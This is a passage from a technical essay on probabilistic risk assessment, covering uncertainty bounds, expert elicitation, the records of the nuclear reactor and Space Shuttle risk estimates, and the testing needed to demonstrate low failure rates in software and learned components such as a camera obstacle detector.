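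How much dependence between failures matters varies with the fault tree. Ferson and colleagues recalculated a textbook example in which a pump can burst a pressure tank. If failures are independent, the probability of a burst is 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ per demand. With no assumption about dependence, it lies between 3 × 10⁻⁵ and 1.4 × 10⁻⁴, so the worst case is only four times the textbook answer. Dependence matters less here than in the braking system because most of the tank's calculated risk comes from two parts that can each cause the accident alone, whereas half of the braking system's risk comes from a joint failure.

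Interval arithmetic can also make bounds wider than necessary if an uncertain number appears more than once in a formula. Suppose two independent events have probabilities p and q, each between 0.5 and 0.9. The probability that at least one occurs is p + q − pq, which interval arithmetic evaluates as 0.19 to 1.55, although no probability can exceed 1. The equivalent expression 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q) uses each number once and gives the correct range, 0.75 to 0.99. In a large fault tree with shared events, finding the tightest bounds may take an impractical amount of computing, but wider, valid bounds still take little computing to find.

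### Evidence theory

Dempster-Shafer theory, or evidence theory, assigns probability to sets of values instead of single values. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 70% chance that the camera's test was representative, in which case the miss rate is between 0.0005 and 0.002. Otherwise the test is uninformative, and the rate could be anything from 0 to 0.1. The engineer assigns 0.7 to the first interval and 0.3 to the second, without specifying how the probability is distributed within each interval.

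The theory then assigns any statement a belief and a plausibility. Belief is the sum of the amounts on sets that guarantee the statement, and plausibility is the sum on sets compatible with it. The statement "the miss rate is at most 0.002" has a belief of 0.7 and a plausibility of 1, while "the miss rate is above 0.01" has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 0.3. The slices of a p-box are also intervals with probabilities attached, so analysts can convert either representation into the other, though converting to a p-box may lose some information.

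Combining evidence from several sources is more controversial. Dempster's rule multiplies the amounts the sources assign, discards contradictory combinations and rescales the rest. Suppose one investigator is 99% sure that low sun caused a miss, and another is 99% sure that a software fault did. If each gives the remaining 1% to a dirty lens, the result is certainty that the lens was dirty. *Combination of Evidence in Dempster-Shafer Theory* (2002), from Sandia National Laboratories, surveys other rules.

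### Asking experts, and checking their answers

Where records are missing, analysts ask experts for estimates. In the best-known structured method, Cooke's Classical Model, each expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for every unknown quantity. The experts also answer seed questions, to which only the analyst knows the answers. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) lists ice sheets, volcanoes and novel engineering systems among the subjects of such studies. People who build risk models of AI systems now use expert elicitation too.

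A well-calibrated expert should find 5% of the true values below the 5th percentile, 45% between there and the median, 45% between the median and the 95th percentile, and 5% above it. If s₁ to s₄ are the fractions observed in N seed questions and p₁ to p₄ are the expected ones, the analyst calculates

T = 2N Σ sₖ ln(sₖ/pₖ)

The calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would get a T at least this large, calculated from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. With 20 seed questions, such an expert should have about two true values outside the 90% intervals. An expert with four outside, two at each end, scores 0.62 if the other 16 are split evenly above and below the expert's medians. An expert with eight outside, four at each end, scores 0.006 if the other 12 are split evenly.

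A second score measures how concentrated the expert's distributions are, because very wide intervals are of little use. The expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, and experts whose calibration falls below a cutoff get no weight. The combined distribution is the weighted average of the experts' distributions. If the two experts above gave equally concentrated answers, the first would have about a hundred times the weight of the second. The simplest alternative is to weight all experts equally.

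*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes two tests by Cooke and Goossens. In the first, teachers at a technical training institution scored significantly better than their students on technical questions, in both calibration and concentration, so the scores do detect expertise. The second compared Cooke's weights with equal weights and with using only the best expert. It measured performance by the product of the same two scores, on the same seed questions that had set the weights, which may have favoured Cooke's method. Neither test establishes that a group that does well on seed questions will also do well on questions whose answers nobody can check. Choosing seed questions similar to those questions should help, and *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) recommends asking about events that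 have not happened yet.

Another weakness of the calibration score is that it treats the seed questions as independent. Suppose all 20 concern failure rates at the same plant, which had a bad year. Many true values will then exceed the expert's 95th percentiles together, and a well-calibrated expert will look badly calibrated. In Calleo's simulations, a test that should have rejected 5% of calibrated experts rejected up to 68%. In three real social-science studies, Calleo estimates that 18 to 21 seed questions provided as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. A corrected score can account for this dependence, but its results for individual experts vary with how the analyst models it.

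### Can one distribution express any state of knowledge?

Many analysts hold that one probability distribution can express any state of knowledge, however poor. On this view a probability is a degree of belief, which a person can measure against a standard case. Suppose an engineer is equally willing to bet that the camera's miss rate exceeds 0.005 and that a ball drawn at random from an urn will be red, when 3 of the urn's 100 balls are red. The engineer's probability that the miss rate exceeds 0.005 is then 3%. Someone who knows less should have a wider distribution. A practical argument, which Aven and Zio accept, is that decision makers consult experts for their judgement and so want to know which values the experts think more likely, which bounds alone don't show.

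The opposing view is that a single distribution overstates what the analyst knows. Ferson and Siegrist argue in *Verified computation with probabilities* that analysts usually assume precise distributions and independence for mathematical convenience, without evidence. Aven and Zio object that if an expert gives only a range, an analyst who spreads probability evenly over it adds information the expert did not give.

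Adding assumptions about distributions and independence can make a result look more certain than the evidence supports. Suppose that a system fails if any of ten components fails, and that we know only that each component's failure probability lies between 0 and 0.001. The system's failure probability could then be anywhere from 0 to about 0.01. If the analyst instead assigns each component's failure probability a uniform distribution and samples the ten probabilities independently, the calculated chance that their total exceeds 0.007 is only about 1%.

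A defender of single distributions can fairly reply that the ten estimates may share an error, and that the analyst should have included this dependence, as the state-of-knowledge correlation does. But the analyst then needs a distribution that describes the dependence, and usually has even less evidence for that.

Another objection, from Dubois, is that if every input has a single distribution, the spread of the output mixes random variation with ignorance, so nobody can tell how much further study would reduce it. Aven and Zio answer that analysts can separate the two by putting distributions on the underlying frequencies, as the two-loop simulation does. This requires that such frequencies exist, and they doubt that one does for a unique event such as a terrorist attack, which has no population of similar cases. For such an event, analysts might assign the same probability of 0.7 whether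 they had a great deal of evidence or almost none.

Satellite operators, for example, use uncertain tracking data to estimate the probability that two objects will collide. In one dimension, suppose a collision happens if the objects pass within 10 metres of each other, and the best estimate is a direct hit. If the standard error is 100 metres, the calculated probability is 8%. If it is 1,000 metres, the probability falls to 0.8%, so worse data make the encounter look safer. *Satellite conjunction analysis and the false confidence theorem* (2017) calls this probability dilution and traces it to a general result that any method that expresses ignorance as a probability distribution will reliably give high probability to some false statements. The theorem doesn't imply that every such statement matters in practice, but it is most worrying when the dangerous outcome occupies a small part of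 a wide range, as a collision does.

The underlying disagreement is about whether a rational person must be able to state a single probability. A single probability implies one fair price for a bet. Walley, a leading theorist of imprecise probability, allows a person to have two prices, a maximum for buying the bet and a higher minimum for selling it. Between the two, they can decline to trade. But a manufacturer cannot decline to choose, because it either sells the vehicle or doesn't.

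### When the bounds are too wide

Critics usually complain that bounds are too wide to support a decision. Williamson, who developed much of the arithmetic of p-boxes, conceded that bounds can quickly become loose, and thought this showed the danger of assuming independence to get a single answer. Ferson and colleagues, who quote him, add that if the bounds are as tight as the inputs allow, an analyst who wants a narrower answer needs more evidence. They advise using the widest bounds only for the parts of a system where no one can justify a stronger assumption.

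Wide bounds on a probability can still settle a decision, depending on how much confidence the decision requires. Aven and Zio report an analysis of a backup shutdown system for a boiling water reactor. When each failure rate had a single probability distribution, the system's mean failure probability was 0.018. A second version described some of the rates more loosely and put the chance that the system's failure probability was 0.01 or less between 21% and 61%. A regulator who required 90% confidence that the failure probability was 0.01 or less could reject the system, but one who required 50% could not decide from these bounds.

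Aven and Zio want to keep single distributions. They recommend that analysts continue to state their degrees of belief and add intervals, sensitivity studies and a plain account of the main assumptions. They think decision makers would typically reject the alternative theories in their technical form, because these add more confusion than insight.

The braking system would easily meet a limit of one failure in 10,000 hours, because even the upper bound on its failure rate is a tenth of that. A limit of one in a million hours falls between the bounds, so the engineer needs to know how often the two sensors fail together. Testing both on the same 100,000 representative obstacles would help a great deal, because the engineer should expect about one joint miss if their misses are independent and about a hundred if the radar misses everything that the camera misses.

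## How accurate have the estimates been for conventional systems?

Engineers have never had perfect risk estimates for conventional hardware, so it would be unfair to demand them for learned components. A fairer standard is the accuracy of past risk assessments for reactors and spacecraft. Analysts estimated the risks of both early on, and both have since had accidents.

### The Reactor Safety Study

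US regulators had little success estimating accident probabilities before the 1970s. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes two estimates that the Atomic Energy Commission obtained in the 1960s. One, based on the little operating data available, showed only that a major accident would happen no more than once in 500 years of operation. The other combined judgement with failure data and ranged from one in 100 million to one in 10 quadrillion per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year). The Commission's staff thought the estimates useless, and the Commission did not publish them.

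In 1972 the Commission asked Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, to lead the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400). Nearly 60 experts worked on the study, drawing event trees and fault trees for two reactors. They estimated one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, according to *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014). Engineers had previously assumed that a severe accident would happen about once in a million years and might kill a huge number of people. The study suggested that such accidents were much more likely but much less deadly.

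The NRC, which took over regulation in 1975, presented the result as reassuring. In a press release, it put a nearby resident's chance of a fatal injury from a reactor accident at one in five billion per year. Critics attacked both the calculations and the executive summary. The NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis, which reported in 1978.

The NRC's chairman, Hendrie (1979), reported the group's findings to Congress. The group praised the method as the best available where there was enough data. It could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but it believed that their error bounds were "greatly understated". It attributed this to inadequate data, questionable statistical procedures and the analysts' inability to quantify common-cause failures.

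Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, an industry report, was more favorable to the study's mean. It concluded that the mean was most likely 12 times too high and, at worst, less than 4 times too low. It still found the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles too narrow by a factor of 13. If these factors apply to the core-melt figure, the true rate was most likely one core melt in 240,000 reactor-years, and no worse than about one in 5,000.

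The NRC accepted the Lewis group's findings in January 1979 and said it did not consider the study's estimate of overall risk reliable. Its staff could still use the method to compare designs and accident sequences, but could use it to estimate a subsystem's absolute failure probability only when they had adequate data.

Two months later, an accident destroyed the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission pointed out that WASH-1400 had calculated this type of accident to be the most probable for a similar reactor. A later NRC review committee, whose report appears in Taylor (1990), *Final Reports of the NUREG-1150 Review Committees*, in effect called this a confirmed prediction. *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short history by the NRC's historian, also credits WASH-1400 with identifying small coolant leaks and operator error as important causes of meltdowns.

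Benjamin and his co-authors give the study less credit. They attribute the meltdown mainly to inadequate diagnostic equipment in the control room. WASH-1400 had not included this factor when it estimated how likely the core was to go without emergency cooling water, so the analysts identified the right kind of accident but missed an important reason for it. One accident is very weak evidence of whether the rate of one in 20,000 was right.

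The NRC's next major study, NUREG-1150, covered five plants. It used formal expert elicitation where data were lacking, and it estimated the risk from fires and earthquakes, for which WASH-1400 had given no figures. Two research groups had produced different estimates of how often strong earthquakes would occur, and the NRC reported results for each instead of merging them. Before it was finished, the study led the owner of the Zion plant in Illinois to commit to changes that would make some of the accident sequences it had identified less frequent.

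### Counting reactor accidents

By the end of 2012, the world's power reactors had run for about 15,000 reactor-years. WASH-1400's estimated rate implies 0.75 core melts in that time. Sources differ on how many there have been.

The table combines counts from Raju's *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (2014), Benjamin and colleagues, and the NRC report *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016).

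| What counts | Accidents | Reactor-years | One accident per |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reactor ever connected to a grid, including experimental ones | 11 | 14,400 | 1,300 |
| Commercial reactors with significant melting, Fukushima as three | 8 | 15,247 | 1,900 |
| The same, with Fukushima as one | 6 | 15,247 | 2,500 |
| Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, and Fukushima as one | 3 | 15,000 | 5,000 |
| United States only (Three Mile Island) | 1 | 3,840 | 3,800 |

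Every count gives a higher rate than one in 20,000, but some counts are stronger evidence against that rate than others. If accidents are independent and the true rate is one in 20,000, the chance of at least six accidents is about 1 in 7,000, and the chance of at least three is 4%. Excluding Chernobyl, a Soviet design quite unlike the two reactors that Rasmussen's team analysed, leaves two accidents, and the chance of at least two is 17%. Raju counts the three Fukushima meltdowns separately because all three reactors contribute to the years of operation. That is right for calculating an average rate, but one tsunami caused all three meltdowns, so a test that treats them as independent would exaggerate the evidence against one in 20,000.

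Benjamin and colleagues conclude that the risk was 4 to 10 times what WASH-1400 predicted. The lower figure comes from three accidents in 15,000 reactor-years, and it matches the industry comparison's upper limit on how far WASH-1400 could have underestimated the risk. The higher figure comes from the first 4,000 reactor-years, which included Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. I would give that figure less weight, because a count that stops soon after an accident tends to overstate the rate.

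Siu and colleagues, who wrote their report to answer criticism of probabilistic risk assessment after Fukushima, object to any worldwide average because reactors differ in design, site and operating rules, and because operators made many changes after Three Mile Island. In recent risk assessments of 61 US reactors, the estimated frequency of core damage ranged from 1 in 250,000 to 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, with an average of about 1 in 20,000.

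The US record is consistent with that average, but this is weak support. At a rate of one in 20,000, the chance of at least one accident in 3,840 reactor-years would be 17%. Siu and colleagues calculate from the US record alone that the rate is between about one in 100,000 and one in 1,250, with 90% probability. The average could be five times too high or too low and still fit the record.

Raju compares the worldwide record with much lower figures, which manufacturers give for new designs. Westinghouse claims one core-damage accident in about 2 million reactor-years for its AP1000, Areva one in 1.4 million for its EPR, and India's nuclear operator one in 10 million for the Russian-designed reactors at Kudankulam. Raju starts from a flat prior and updates it with n accidents in T reactor-years. The probability that the true rate is below some very small value λ is then approximately

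(λT)^(n + 1) / (n + 1)!

For six accidents and a rate of one in 10 million, this is about 4 × 10⁻²⁴. Raju concludes that the record rules out the manufacturers' figures, even if safety improved exponentially over time or varied between regions.

The calculation shows that the reactors in this record were not that safe. It is less conclusive about new designs, because their owners claim they are different. The claimed rates are about 550 to 4,000 times lower than the historical rate of one accident in 2,500 reactor-years. No operating experience yet supports an improvement of that size, so the figures depend entirely on the models.

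Estimates for parts of a plant have been more accurate. Siu and colleagues cite a comparison of PRA estimates with operating data for five types of safety system. The estimates were reasonably consistent with the data for four types, and there was too little data to judge the fifth. Operating records showed that early analysts, relying on expert judgement, had overestimated how often initiating events would occur. The method therefore looks most accurate for failures that are common enough to count, and the larger errors seem to enter when analysts combine those failures to model accidents.

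### The Space Shuttle

NASA's first estimates were much worse. When the Shuttle first flew in 1981, the agency assured the public that it was as safe as a Boeing 747, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*. Managers at the time estimated one loss in 100,000 flights and engineers about one in 100, according to a news report reposted on collectSPACE. Formal analyses disagreed almost as much. Benjamin and colleagues report that one by Wiggins gave between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, while one by Weatherwax gave 1 in 35.

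The Shuttle flew 135 times. NASA lost Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, a rate of about one loss in 68 flights. The table shows how likely at least two losses would have been if each early estimate had been correct for every flight.

| Estimated chance of loss per flight | Expected losses in 135 flights | Chance of at least two |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 (managers) | 0.001 | 1 in 1.1 million |
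| 1 in 10,000 (Wiggins, low) | 0.01 | 1 in 11,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 (Wiggins, high) | 0.1 | 1 in 120 |
| 1 in 100 (engineers) | 1.4 | 39% |
| 1 in 35 (Weatherwax) | 3.9 | 90% |

The record practically rules out the managers' figure but doesn't show whether the engineers' figure or Weatherwax's is more accurate. NASA's later estimates were much closer to the record. Two limited-scope assessments gave 1 in 131 and 1 in 234, and the full-scope ones ranged from 1 in 161 to 1 in 90.

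*Shuttle Risk Progression* combined NASA's last model with the lessons of 30 years of flights to estimate, in hindsight, the risk at each stage of the programme. Benjamin and colleagues report a result of 1 in 12 for the first flight. The news report gives slightly different figures of 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next sixteen. At those rates, the expected number of losses in the first 25 flights was 2.6, and NASA had one. The chance of one or fewer losses was about 25%, so the hindsight estimate is plausible, though it may be too high.

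Benjamin and colleagues then asked how much of the risk a good assessment could have found without hindsight. In the same model, they replaced the probabilities for debris strikes and solid rocket failure with the values analysts would have used if neither accident had happened. Just before Challenger's last flight, the risk calculated this way was about a fifth of the risk calculated with hindsight, so even a detailed assessment would have missed most of the risk.

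Both accidents involved interactions between parts that designers had not meant to interact. On Challenger, hot gas escaped from a booster joint and struck the external fuel tank. On Columbia, foam from the tank hit the wing and made a hole that let in hot gas during re-entry. Testing each subsystem on its own tends not to reveal such interactions, and NASA could not afford enough full test flights to measure a small probability.

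Other launch vehicles have had histories like the Shuttle's. Cross and Vesely, in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, report that new launch vehicles have failed much more often in their early flights than risk assessments predicted, because those assessments usually describe a mature vehicle. Benjamin and colleagues put the early risk at about 10 times the known risk for the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets, and 3 times for the American Atlas. The two risks were about equal for Delta, whose designers had started from an older rocket, Thor, and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable. The chance of loss halved after about 40 flights for all these vehicles, as engineers found and fixed the causes of each failure.

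For a new and complex conventional system, the true risk has often been 3 to 10 times the calculated risk, and the gap has narrowed only with operating experience. This range gives a rough standard for learned components. If a learned component added an error of that size, the assessment would be worse, but no worse than engineers are used to.

Analysts can try to allow for the gap in advance. Everett and Dezfuli (2018), in *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, add an "unknown causes" event to the fault tree, joined to the known causes by an OR gate. If K is the failure probability from known causes and T is a judgement of the total, based on similar systems, and the known and unknown causes are independent, then the probability U of failure from unknown causes is

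U = (T − K) / (1 − K)

They note that the failure rates of launch vehicles have historically levelled off at about 1 in 200. If the fault tree for a new rocket gives 1 in 1,000 but its engineers expect it to do no better than 1 in 200, U is about 1 in 250, four times the risk from all the causes in the tree. The method includes this doubt in the calculation, but it needs similar systems with a known record, which the first system of its kind does not have.

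### Different analysts, different answers

The early Shuttle estimates differed by a factor of about 3,000 for the same vehicle. Estimates of how often a reactor would fail to shut down in an emergency differed even more. Wellock recounts that E. P. Epler, a consultant to the Commission's safety advisers, estimated around 1969 that shutdown systems failed about once in 1,000 demands. General Electric, which made the reactors, claimed odds of less than 1 in 400 trillion. Other experts in the United States, Canada and Britain gave figures between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000.

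Epler had included common-cause failures, such as an electrical fire or a manufacturing defect shared by all the backup parts. One such defect had already disabled the shutdown relays of a reactor in West Germany. A calculation that multiplies the failure probabilities of redundant parts can produce almost any small number. Raju cites a 1966 General Electric estimate that multiplied three subsystem failure probabilities of 1 in 100 to get 1 in a million. If the subsystems share a single cause of failure with a probability of 1 in 10,000, they will all fail at least that often, however many backups there are.

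Risk estimates for chemical plants show a similar spread. Pasman and Rogers, in *Can we verify and intrinsically validate risk assessment results?*, report that analysts working independently can reach results that differ by orders of magnitude. They think the worst problems are in identifying hazards, defining scenarios and finding failure rates. Better sampling would not fix these problems, because analysts settle all three before the calculation starts.

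Published ranges mostly don't account for such choices. In nuclear studies from the 1980s, including NUREG-1150, the 95th percentile of the core-damage frequency was usually at least about ten times the 5th. According to Siu and colleagues, such ranges typically reflect only uncertainty about the model's parameters.

Model uncertainty can be far larger than statistical uncertainty. El-Shanawany, in *Propagating Uncertainty in Phenomenological Analysis into Probabilistic Safety Analysis*, cites case studies of success criteria, the rules in a model for what equipment is enough to prevent an accident. In these studies, which used the pumps of a backup cooling system as an example, uncertainty about the criteria changed the results by orders of magnitude more than statistical uncertainty about failure rates did. Other systems may be less sensitive.

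The braking system has the same problem on a smaller scale. Its 90% range spans a factor of about 12, but complete dependence between the sensors would raise the failure rate fiftyfold. An engineer who reported only the 90% range would omit the largest uncertainty.

### Is PRA better at ranking risks?

Many practitioners accept that the absolute numbers are poor but say that the main purpose of a risk assessment is to find a system's weak points. According to *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview*, by Hamlin, Canga and colleagues, NASA used its Shuttle assessment to identify what contributed most to the risk and help managers reduce it. The committee that reviewed NUREG-1150 considered this the most important use of the method.

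WASH-1400 showed that small pipe breaks could contribute more to the risk than the rupture of the largest pipe, which had seemed the main danger. It also found that if the valves between the high-pressure and low-pressure cooling systems failed, radioactive material could escape without passing through the containment building. Later studies of the same kind led Swedish and German operators to change their plants.

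Comparisons can also be more reliable than totals because some errors cancel. If a model underestimates every contribution to the risk by a factor of five, the total is wrong by the same factor, but the ranking of the contributions is still correct. For the same reason, Siu and colleagues consider the calculated difference between a plant's risk before and after a modification to be less sensitive to many uncertainties than either figure alone.

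But the errors cancel only if they affect all the contributions about equally, and for the Shuttle they did not. Without hindsight, analysts would have greatly underestimated the risks of debris strikes and solid rocket failure, which caused the two losses. They would have ranked the remaining risks and sent engineers to work on those. Everett and Dezfuli conclude more generally that a conventional assessment may not identify the subsystems that dominate the total risk.

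Deliberately cautious assumptions can also distort the ranking of contributors to risk. El-Shanawany gives an invented example in which an operator must start a backup shutdown system. With the conventional assumption that the operator has only three hours, the error probability is 0.001, so operator error ranks as the largest contributor, ahead of a valve that fails with probability 0.0009. But the operator probably has much longer, and averaging over the possible times reduces the error probability to about 0.00065, which makes the valve the largest contributor. An owner who relied on the first analysis might retrain the operators when a better valve would have reduced the risk more.

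The absolute accuracy of PRA estimates matters because regulators use them to check plants against numerical limits as well as for ranking. The NRC compares the estimated frequency of core damage with numerical guidelines, and Siu and colleagues reject the view that only the qualitative insights matter. According to Raju, Indian licensing guidelines suggest that a new plant's estimated frequency should be below 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year.

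In the braking system, both the total risk and the ranking of components by risk depend on whether the camera and radar miss obstacles independently. If they do, the sensors contribute as much to the risk as the brakes, and an engineer could reasonably improve either first. If the radar misses everything the camera misses, the sensors account for 99% of the risk, and better brakes would make almost no difference.

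## How much testing does a failure probability need?

Past risk estimates were most accurate for failures that happen often enough for engineers to count them, such as those of worn pumps and valves. Neither hand-written nor learned software wears out, so its failure probability needs a different explanation. Engineers have studied this problem for much longer in hand-written programs than in learned components.

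### Why a program can have a failure probability

In one sense a program has no failure probability because, as Butler and Finelli point out in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), it either meets its specification or does not. But a faulty program's failures look random to an observer, because it fails only on inputs that reach the fault, and those inputs arrive at unpredictable times.

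Engineers call the probability distribution of a program's inputs in use its operational profile. The program's failure probability is the total probability of the inputs on which it fails. For example, a program that processes each day's date and fails only on 29 February has a failure probability of about 1 in 1,461 per day. It would never fail for a user who ran it only in July, so the failure probability depends on both the program and how it is used.

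The camera's miss probability is likewise the share of obstacles that the detector misses, with each kind of obstacle weighted by how often the vehicle meets it.

### The failure-free test rule

Suppose that a component fails with probability p on each demand, and that testers draw the demands independently from the operational profile. The chance that it passes n demands in a row is (1 − p)^n. To rule out a failure probability of p or more with 95% confidence, testers need enough demands to bring that chance down to 5%:

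(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), or about 3/p when p is small

For p = 0.001, n is 2,995, or about 3,000 demands. For a component that runs continuously and fails at a rate λ per hour, the chance of surviving t hours is exp(−λt), so the required time is about 3/λ. At 99% confidence, 4.6 replaces 3. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) tabulates the results for limits down to 1 in 100 million per hour. The last row below applies the same formula to a stricter limit.

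| Limit to demonstrate | Failure-free test, 95% confidence | Failure-free test, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 per demand | 3,000 demands | 4,600 demands |
| 1 in 10,000 per demand | 30,000 demands | 46,000 demands |
| 1 in 100 million per hour | 300 million hours | 460 million hours |
| 1 in a billion per hour | 3 billion hours | 4.6 billion hours |

Three billion hours is about 340,000 years for a single machine.

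If the component fails once during the test, 95% confidence requires about 4.7/p demands instead of 3/p, and if it fails twice, 6.3/p. Good components often need these longer tests. One that fails on average once in 10,000 demands, ten times better than the limit of 1 in 1,000, has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 demands.

A fault tree can reduce the testing needed. Showing directly that the braking system's failure probability is at most 0.00002 per demand would take 150,000 emergencies without a failure, or 15 million hours of driving. Testing the sensors separately would take about 3,000 obstacles for the camera's limit of 0.001 and 300 for the radar's limit of 0.01. The brakes would need 300,000 demands, but engineers can run them on a test bench and use records from other vehicles. This reduction depends on the camera and the radar missing obstacles independently, which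 separate tests cannot check.

The rule also has conditions that Ladkin and Littlewood say engineers often overlook. The trials must be independent, future inputs must have the same distribution as the test inputs, and testers must detect every failure. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a client who claims 100 million failure-free hours for an operating system. An operating system carries information from one hour to the next, so an hour is not an independent trial. At best, a trial is a whole run from start-up to shutdown, with every input in between, and the client has far fewer of those.

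It is hard for testers to catch every failure of a camera-based obstacle detector. Somebody has to mark the obstacles in the test images, and if that person overlooks the same half-hidden cyclist as the detector, nobody counts the miss.

### One failure in a billion hours

Butler and Finelli considered systems such as aircraft flight controls, for which engineers have traditionally required a failure probability between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion for a flight of one to ten hours. At 1 in a billion for a ten-hour flight, the average time to a failure is 10 billion hours, so testers with one copy would wait an average of 1.1 million years to see a failure. With 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years, and such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely use more than ten.

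Extrapolating from the improvement as programmers fix faults is unlikely to avoid the long testing of the final version, because the later faults would take so long to appear. Butler and Finelli tried it with data from an earlier experiment by Nagel and Skrivan. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. On the fitted trend, each fix divides this probability by about four. A flight control program may process ten inputs a second, so the requirement is about 3 failures in 10¹⁵ inputs. If the trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 fixes, but the 23rd fault would take 340,000 years to appear. Across the six programs in the experiment, the wait for the last fault would range from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

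They found an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and that testers can run quickly. A program that handles one input a day, at a tenth of a second per test, would need only 1.3 years of testing. Emergency braking is also rarely needed. At 0.01 demands an hour, a limit of 1 failure in a billion hours is equivalent to 1 in 10 million demands, which takes 30 million failure-free demands to demonstrate. A computer that replayed ten recorded emergencies a second would finish in 35 days, but recording that many, at one emergency per 100 hours, would take 3 billion hours of driving. Engineers could stage or simulate the emergencies instead, but would then have to show that these resemble real ones.

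Butler and Finelli also rejected combining several independently written versions of a program as a way to reach such low probabilities, because no feasible experiment could show that the versions fail independently.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by Bayesian reasoning in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, also published in 1993. Suppose an analyst starts with a flat prior over the failure rate, and the program then runs for t hours without failing. The posterior probability that it will survive another s hours is

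t / (t + s)

When s equals t, this is one half, so a year without failure justifies only even odds of a second failure-free year. For the chance of failure on a ten-hour flight to be 1 in a billion, t must be 10 billion hours, the same figure as Butler and Finelli's.

### What prior evidence can add

Before testing a program, engineers usually know how it was built and how its predecessors performed, and they sometimes have a mathematical proof that part of it is correct. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that such evidence could make up for the missing test hours at the most demanding reliability levels.

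A short test barely distinguishes between very small failure rates. A program that fails once in 10 million hours has a 99.9% chance of surviving a 10,000-hour test, and one that fails once in a billion hours has a 99.999% chance. Passing the test hardly changes the relative odds of the two rates, so an analyst who claims the lower rate afterwards must have believed it beforehand.

The problem is easier at moderate levels, but the analyst still has to choose a prior, and its shape can affect the answer. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial prior. The engineer states a single belief, such as one percentile of the failure probability. The analyst then searches all the priors consistent with that belief for the one that gives the least favourable conclusion. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues developed the approach in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability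 of Software-Based Systems* (2011).

Suppose engineers redesign the camera detector. From experience with earlier versions, they are 90% sure its miss probability is at most 1 in 10,000, but they are unwilling to say more about that probability. They want to be 95% sure it is at most 1 in 1,000. The detector then misses none of n test obstacles.

The least favourable prior puts the 90% exactly at 1 in 10,000, because any lower miss probability would make the failure-free test more likely and raise the final confidence. It puts the other 10% just above 1 in 1,000, because among the unacceptable values that one is the most likely to pass the test. Bayes' theorem then gives

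confidence = 0.9 × 0.9999^n / (0.9 × 0.9999^n + 0.1 × 0.999^n)

This reaches 95% at n = 830. The table shows how the answer depends on the initial belief.

| Initial confidence that the miss probability is at most 1 in 10,000 | Failure-free obstacles needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 830 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 10% | 5,710 |

The ordinary rule's 3,000 demands correspond to an initial confidence of about 56%. Good prior evidence can reduce the test to fewer than 1,000 demands, while someone who starts with less than 56% confidence needs more than 3,000.

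The saving is too small to make testing practical for the most demanding limits. With the same 90% belief, scaled down to a limit of 1 in a billion per hour, the test would still take 830 million hours. A single miss also reduces the confidence to zero, because the least favourable prior then puts the 90% at a miss probability of zero, which the miss has ruled out. To avoid this, the engineers must also state the lowest miss probability they find believable.

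For hand-written software, Ladkin and Littlewood mention related work that combines operating history with evidence that the program contains no faults. A proof of correctness may justify some belief that a short program is fault-free, but there is no basis for believing this of a detector that has already missed 100 obstacles.

### The reliability assessment model

A learned detector may classify one image correctly and misclassify an almost identical one, so a single success is weak evidence about similar inputs. Researchers call a model robust if small changes to an input do not change its output. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) combines tests of robustness with the operational profile to estimate the probability that a classifier will misclassify its next input.

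They divide the possible inputs into small cells. If a fraction Opᵢ of the inputs in use falls in cell i, and the classifier gets a fraction λᵢ of that cell wrong, its overall failure probability is

λ = Σ Opᵢ λᵢ

Suppose that 99% of obstacles appear in ordinary light, where the camera misses a fraction 0.0005 of them, and 1% appear in low sun, where it misses 0.05. The overall miss probability is 0.000495 + 0.0005, or about 0.001, and half of it comes from the low-sun obstacles. A test set with equal numbers of both would give a raw miss rate of about 0.025, which is 25 times too high, so the results need to be weighted by how often each condition occurs.

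The calculation has four steps.

1. Measure the smallest distance between two images in the data that have different correct labels, and make the cells smaller than this. Every input in a cell should then have the same correct label.
2. Estimate how often inputs fall in each cell by smoothing the distribution of the collected data.
3. Generate random inputs inside each cell and count how many the classifier gets wrong. If a cell contains no labelled data, take the classifier's most frequent answer in that cell as the correct one.
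4. Add up the weighted results, together with their variances.

Dong and colleagues first applied this to artificial data sets of points in a square, each divided into 62,500 or 250,000 cells.

| Data set | Error on test data | Estimated failure probability |
|---|---|---|
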